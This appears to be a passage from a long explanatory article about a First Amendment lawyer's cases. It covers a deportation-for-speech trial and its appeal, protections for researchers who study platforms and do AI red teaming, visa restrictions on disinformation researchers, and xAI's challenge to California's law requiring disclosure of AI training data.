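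In its daily trial summaries, the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025) says Abdo questioned one witness, Sara Johnson, who was Öztürk's academic adviser. Johnson confirmed that Öztürk was the person arrested in a widely seen video and authenticated Öztürk's Canary Mission profile. Her testimony was useful, but questioning her was routine. Abdo was also a public spokesman for the case, and as litigation director he probably helped shape it, though the trial record doesn't show how much.

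### The government's defense and the ruling

The government first argued that the policy did not exist. Armstrong called the idea "silly" and said he had applied longstanding immigration law. William Kanellis, a government lawyer, pointed out that officials had arrested only 18 of about 5,000 people they investigated. But a government can frighten people into silence without arresting most of them. Peter Hatch, who oversaw the analysts, testified that they dropped most leads when they could not find ties to protests. He meant this as evidence of ordinary procedure, but it suggests that the analysts were looking for protest activity.

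Rubio argued more directly in public that nobody has a right to a visa and that "if you have the power to deny, you have the power to revoke." Officials may turn away an applicant abroad who praises Hamas, so in his view they should be able to remove a student who does the same after arriving. He also said that protesters had taken over buildings and harassed Jewish students, conduct that the First Amendment does not protect.

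Some precedent supports giving the government this much latitude. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Supreme Court allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members. The plaintiffs relied on *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court wrote that noncitizens living in the country have freedom of speech. At the start of the trial, Young asked whether such noncitizens had the same First Amendment rights as citizens, and a government lawyer said yes, Good Morning America reported. The government later said there were "nuances" involving immigration, national security and foreign policy.

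On September 30, 2025, Young ruled for the plaintiffs in a 161-page opinion. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that Rubio, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem and their subordinates had deliberately set out to chill the speech of the associations' noncitizen members by making examples of a few people. Young held that the policy discriminated based on viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment, and also violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

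Young wrote that the limits on free speech "are the same for both citizens and non-citizens alike." Abdo had been more cautious before the trial, acknowledging legitimate questions about the full extent of noncitizens' rights but saying that peaceful political protest was clearly protected. The plaintiffs also take this narrower position in their appeal brief. It is easier to defend because the judges would not have to settle every difference between citizens and noncitizens.

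The government makes two other arguments on appeal about whether the case belonged in Young's court. One is that the professors lack standing because their fear is subjective. For this it cites *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the 2013 decision that defeated Jaffer's surveillance challenge. The professors have better evidence than the plaintiffs in that case, since officials had publicly threatened people for the kind of speech the professors wanted to engage in and had arrested some of those people. The appeal brief also cites later Supreme Court decisions that allow suits over a credible threat of enforcement.

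The government also argues that Congress requires most challenges to deportation to go through immigration courts and then directly to the federal appeals courts. The plaintiffs reply that those limits apply to individuals contesting their own deportations, not to associations, which can never be in deportation proceedings. In January 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that a trial judge lacked jurisdiction over Khalil's challenge to his detention. His case is different because he was already in deportation proceedings, but the decision shows that the government's argument is serious. It may be the government's best chance of reversal, since the plaintiffs say the government does not contest Young's factual findings.

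### The remedy and the appeal

In Democracy Now!'s *Mahmoud Khalil Hails Judge's Scathing Ruling Against Trump Efforts* (2025), Abdo said he hoped the ruling would help in "breaking the spell" of fear. Whether it would depended partly on the remedy, which Young left for later. On January 22, 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but did not issue the injunction the plaintiffs wanted.

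He added a protection that the plaintiffs had not requested. If people who had been AAUP or MESA members during the litigation challenged a harmful change to their immigration status in court, the judge would presume that the government was retaliating for their speech. The government could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit stayed this part of the order on April 7. The stay did not cover the declaration or the order setting the policy aside. The plaintiffs did not oppose the stay and do not defend the presumption on appeal.

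Both sides appealed. The plaintiffs filed their cross-appeal on February 24 to seek an injunction. They argue that setting the policy aside does little if officials deny it ever existed and claim they can keep using the same powers against the same speech. But federal law limits lower courts' power to block the operation of some immigration provisions, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. The plaintiffs say neither rule prevents the order they want.

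In their August 2026 brief, they also warn that the administration has used the same arguments against other noncitizens, including the online-safety researchers in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. That month Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, also ruled that deporting foreign students for their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The government filed its response in the First Circuit on October 29. The briefing is complete, and the parties are waiting for an argument date (Knight First Amendment Institute, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*).

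### Secret opinions, spyware and jail mail

Abdo's biographies name three other subjects of litigation: government legal opinions, spyware and jail mail. The Institute has sued for the release of formal opinions by the Office of Legal Counsel, arguing that the public should be able to read opinions that the executive branch treats as binding law. The government usually answers that lawyers give franker advice in private. In the NSO Group case, the Institute represents journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, who say that someone used the Israeli company's Pegasus spyware to hack their phones. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2024, ruling that it belonged in another country's courts, but an appeals court revived it in 2025 and sent it back. The jail mail case, filed in 2023, challenges San Mateo County, California, for replacing prisoners' paper letters with digital scans. Jails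 usually say that scanning keeps out drugs, while the plaintiffs object to the loss of the originals and the surveillance of people who write to prisoners. Columbia Law School still lists all three subjects among Abdo's recent work, but it does not give the outcome of the legal opinion or jail mail cases or specify his role in them.

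## Legal protection for research on platforms and AI

Most of Abdo's cases are against governments, but he has also spent years opposing legal threats from companies. Social media platforms affect what billions of people read about politics, and he thinks the public can't judge that influence if the companies decide who may study it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research* (2019), he said that "Facebook's human and algorithmic decisions are shaping public discourse" and that the company obstructed much of the research that could explain how. Since the First Amendment does not bind Facebook, Abdo and his colleagues have tried to change the company's contracts and the laws that reinforce them.

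### Why researchers fear the platforms' rules

Researchers often study platforms by scraping, which means automatically collecting information from web pages, or by setting up test accounts. Scraping lets them examine thousands of posts at once, and test accounts show how a platform treats different kinds of people. TheirTube, a project funded by Mozilla, uses six accounts with different political leanings to compare YouTube's recommendations. Facebook's terms of service ban both accounts created only for research and scraping without the company's permission.

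Anyone who breaks a platform's terms of service can lose their account or be sued for breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, adds the risk of prosecution. Congress passed it in 1986, after President Reagan saw the film *WarGames* and asked his advisers whether a teenager could break into a Pentagon computer, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press article *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform*. The law punishes people who use a computer "without authorization" but does not properly define the phrase. By 2018, some courts had applied it to people who violated a website's terms by scraping it or using fake accounts.

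Prosecutors had used the law this way against Lori Drew, who bullied a teenage girl through a fake MySpace account. The girl killed herself. A judge later overturned Drew's conviction because her behavior, however cruel, was not hacking. The prosecutors' theory depended on the account breaking MySpace's rules, so it could also have applied to a journalist who broke a website's rules by using a fake account to test for discriminatory ads.

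### The safe harbor proposed to Facebook

On August 6, 2018, the Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbor to its terms of service, meaning a promise not to punish research that met set conditions. It wrote on behalf of five journalists and researchers, including Kashmir Hill, a Gizmodo reporter, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Abdo said such people "shouldn't have to operate under the threat of legal sanction," the Institute reported. The letter also argued that using the anti-hacking law against public-interest research would violate the First Amendment, an argument that is easier to make about a federal statute than about a private contract.

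The safe harbor would have let researchers scrape public information and use temporary research accounts for work in the public interest. In return, they would have had to protect users' privacy, identify their research accounts as such, and not sell the data. They could have published information that readily identified a user only if the public interest clearly outweighed the user's interest in privacy, according to The Hill's *Facebook asked to ease data rules for journalists, researchers*.

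Facebook acknowledged its terms "sometimes get in the way" of this work but said researchers could get the data they needed through other channels. More than 200 researchers disagreed in an open letter published on June 12, 2019. One of them, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, said many rigorous studies of such a personalized service were impossible without automated collection, test accounts or large numbers of volunteers.

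After months of talks, Facebook rejected the proposal, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones. CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) had anticipated this difficulty. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had benefited from harvested user data, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, had used fake accounts. The Institute was asking Facebook to permit versions of both techniques soon after these scandals.

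### Facebook and the New York University researchers

In October 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University were studying disinformation in Facebook ads with Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that volunteers installed. It copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with limited information about how advertisers had targeted those ads. The researchers used this data to show that Facebook's public archive of political ads had missed tens of thousands of them.

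On October 16, Facebook demanded that they stop using the plug-in, but they refused. On August 3, 2021, Facebook closed their accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020). The closures also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools. The Institute and the law firm Ballard Spahr represented the pair. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, because Facebook had objected to the plug-in for almost ten months.

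Facebook defended the closures on privacy grounds. It said that volunteers could consent to share their own data, but that Ad Observer also collected information about people who had never installed it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had shown how serious this problem could be. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had offered Facebook users a personality quiz that also collected their friends' data. About 270,000 people installed it, and Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million. Kogan could also have called himself a researcher, and Facebook could not retrieve the data once he had passed it on.

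Facebook also had a legal duty to protect user data. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer privacy law, fined the company $5 billion and ordered it to supervise outside developers' access to user data more closely. Facebook said it had closed the accounts in line with the privacy program that this order required. A company under such an order has a strong reason to refuse exceptions, since it might be fined heavily for a leak but gains little from research that criticizes it.

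Two days after the closures, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could still decide that a particular tool was unsafe, but it could no longer say that the FTC order had required the closures.

The Institute replied that independent research often protects privacy. Gizmodo, for example, built a tool to study how Facebook suggested friends, and found that it was recommending sex workers to their clients even when the workers had carefully separated their two identities. The tool kept its data on users' own computers unless they chose to share it, but Facebook still sent Gizmodo a cease-and-desist letter. The Institute also noted that federal law allows medical research on very sensitive records, under certain conditions. The privacy argument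 was fairly easy to make for Ad Observer because it mainly collected ads, which advertisers pay to show to strangers. Scraping ordinary users' posts raises harder questions, even when the posts are public.

### From a contract to a law

In January 2022, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, by Abdo, Ramya Krishnan and three others. They had drafted a bill that would protect researchers from civil suits and criminal charges whether or not the platforms agreed, instead of continuing to ask for a voluntary exception.

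By then the Supreme Court had narrowed the anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it compared access to a computer to a gate that is either up or down, so a person who may open a file does not violate the law by opening it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling suggests that researchers may scrape pages they are already allowed to see, but the Court did not decide whether a contract alone could make access unauthorized. Abdo and his co-authors worried that a platform could rewrite "you may not scrape" as "you may not enter if you scrape." They also thought it unclear whether getting past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, would count as unauthorized access.

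The draft covers scraping, data that users donate and research accounts. A project must aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the researcher may not use the data for anything else or give it to a government. Researchers must take reasonable steps to protect users' privacy and avoid misleading them, and their work must not materially burden the platform. The FTC would write the detailed rules. Anyone could qualify, with or without a university post or press card, both because useful research often comes from people without credentials and to keep platforms and officials from deciding who counts as a journalist.

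The drawback of this openness is that researchers have no license to show in advance, so a researcher sued by a platform would have to prove in court that the project met the conditions. A large newspaper could do that, but a graduate student might still give up after the first letter from a company's lawyers. The draft also leaves platforms free to put up technical barriers and does not forbid them to close accounts. It would have protected Edelson and McCoy from a lawsuit, but probably would not have kept their accounts open.

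Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the safe harbor almost word for word into a draft of their Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would also require platforms to share data with approved researchers. The version they introduced in the U.S. Congress in late 2022 included a safe harbor for social media research, but that Congress ended without passing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Platform Accountability and Transparency* still calls for such a law.

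Researchers' access to platform data has since become harder. Meta (Facebook's parent company), Reddit and X have withdrawn data tools that researchers once used, according to Tech Policy Press' *Seeing the Digital Sphere*. In November 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute published *Better Access: Data for the Common Good*, a plan for opening up the public platform data with the most influence on civic life. Abdo and Edelson are among the plan's 20 authors. *Why Independent Researchers Need Better Access to Platform Data* (Hendrix, 2025) discussed the plan at its launch.

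### Independent testing of AI models

Researchers who test AI models face some of the same threats. They often do "red teaming," trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output to find its flaws. Companies' terms usually prohibit this because people with worse motives use the same techniques. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to protect testers who act in good faith. They cited the 2022 paper by Abdo and his co-authors as earlier work on the same problem for social media. The AI proposal has 23 authors, including Narayanan, who had joined the 2018 request to Facebook, but not Abdo.

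AI testers depend more on accounts than social media researchers do. A researcher can read many public posts without logging in, but only the person who asks a chatbot a question can see its answer. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted companies to promise both a legal safe harbor, under which they would not sue researchers who followed accepted rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbor, under which they would not suspend those researchers' accounts. The 2022 draft lacked the protection against suspension.

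The companies would probably raise the same objection as Facebook, since a company that sees someone asking its model for weapon-making instructions can't easily tell whether that person is a safety researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Advance approval would help companies more than appeals would, but it could exclude the uncredentialed researchers whom Abdo and his co-authors had tried to protect.

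The Knight First Amendment Institute reported that OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Other companies did less. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven major developers the researchers had examined offered comprehensive protection.

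Officials have not provided the missing legal protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI researchers from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. If that is right, the exemption would not have helped much, and account suspensions matter more than the threat of copyright suits.

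### When the government threatens the researchers

The New York University dispute also led to the founding in 2022 of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries. By 2026 its members had to worry about the US government as well as the platforms.

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans." An internal memo gave examples such as foreign officials who threatened to arrest people for posts on American platforms. In December the State Department reportedly told consular officers to look for fact-checking, content moderation and similar work in the job histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled workers. Officers who found such work were to try to refuse the visa.

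That month Rubio also barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk about penalties under European law. The others worked for nonprofits that studied disinformation or helped targets of online abuse. Imran Ahmed, who ran one of those nonprofits, was a lawful permanent resident living in the United States, and Rubio declared him deportable.

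The Institute and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research on March 9, 2026. The coalition's *Plaintiff's Motion for Section 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists Abdo as one of seven Knight First Amendment Institute lawyers on the case, and he entered his appearance on March 30. His colleague Carrie DeCell filed the complaint and signed the motion with Naomi Gilens of Protect Democracy. These records don't suggest that Abdo leads the team.

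The government defended the policy mainly as a way to stop foreign states from censoring Americans. A foreign regulator that threatens an American company with fines can make it delete posts that are lawful in the United States, and American voters have no say over that regulator. Courts also usually defer to the executive branch on visas. At the hearing, a government lawyer said that someone with no ties to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy."

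Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stayed the policy on July 14. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who coerce American platforms. But the government had not connected the nonprofit leaders to any use of foreign government power. Its lawyer told him it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases. Boasberg found this hard to accept, since the State Department had publicly presented them as examples of the policy and said it was ready to add more names. He concluded that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because someone who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry.

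As in *AAUP v. Rubio*, the government argued that the plaintiffs' fear was subjective. Boasberg relied on concrete harm to the coalition itself. Members had taken their names off its website and refused to be credited in its research. It had suspended events in the United States and split its annual summit between two countries, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that nobody had to cross a border. The government had already acted against the leaders of two member organizations.

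Boasberg stayed the policy rather than issuing an injunction against officials. Because a stay suspends the policy itself, it also protects people outside the coalition. The stay is temporary, and Boasberg did not decide whether the government could exclude or deport any particular person. He also declined to grant the broad protection against retaliation the coalition had requested.

The two sides disagreed about what the stay covered. The coalition asked for clarification in August, and the court granted part of the request on October 1. On November 4, the court ruled that the stay also covered paragraph 8, a disputed provision, according to the docket the Knight First Amendment Institute published.

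### California's disclosure law and xAI

The public can learn how a company's systems work through independent research or through disclosures that a government requires. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the law. In 2026 Abdo and three colleagues signed an amicus brief defending the law in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit.

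The First Amendment limits the government's power both to silence people and to make them speak. A state can't force a schoolchild to salute the flag, for example. But courts give governments more room to require factual statements about products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome.

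xAI's best argument is that the choice of training data is not just a fact about a product. Developers decide what to include and leave out, partly according to what they want a model to say, and a state that makes them explain those choices could pressure them to choose differently. The company can point to a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision in favor of X, Musk's social media platform. The judges held that California probably could not make platforms report how they defined controversial categories such as hate speech and disinformation. xAI also says that disclosure would expose its trade secrets, but that is mainly a claim about property.

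According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the brief argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to pass laws that give people accurate and useful information about commercial products. This seems right for most of what California requires, since the source of a dataset is a matter of fact and doesn't involve the political judgment that defining hate speech does. The argument is weaker if officials demand so much detail that a company has to defend its editorial choices. The brief doesn't commit Abdo to a view on whether a chatbot's output is itself protected speech.

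The trial court had refused to block the law while the case continued, and the brief asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision on the First Amendment claim. Even if xAI loses the appeal, it can keep challenging the law in the trial court.

Abdo's support for the law is compatible with his reliance in 2017 on *NAACP v. Alabama*, a ruling against forced disclosure, as long as officials don't use the disclosed facts to punish opinions. Alabama had demanded the names of a group's members, while California's law requires facts about a commercial product. An attorney general who disliked a chatbot's politics could still search its developer's disclosures for a reason to investigate, and judges who had given the state substantial leeway might find it harder to intervene. The law reduces that risk by applying to developers regardless of the views their models express, and by requiring only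 a summary of the data instead of the data itself.
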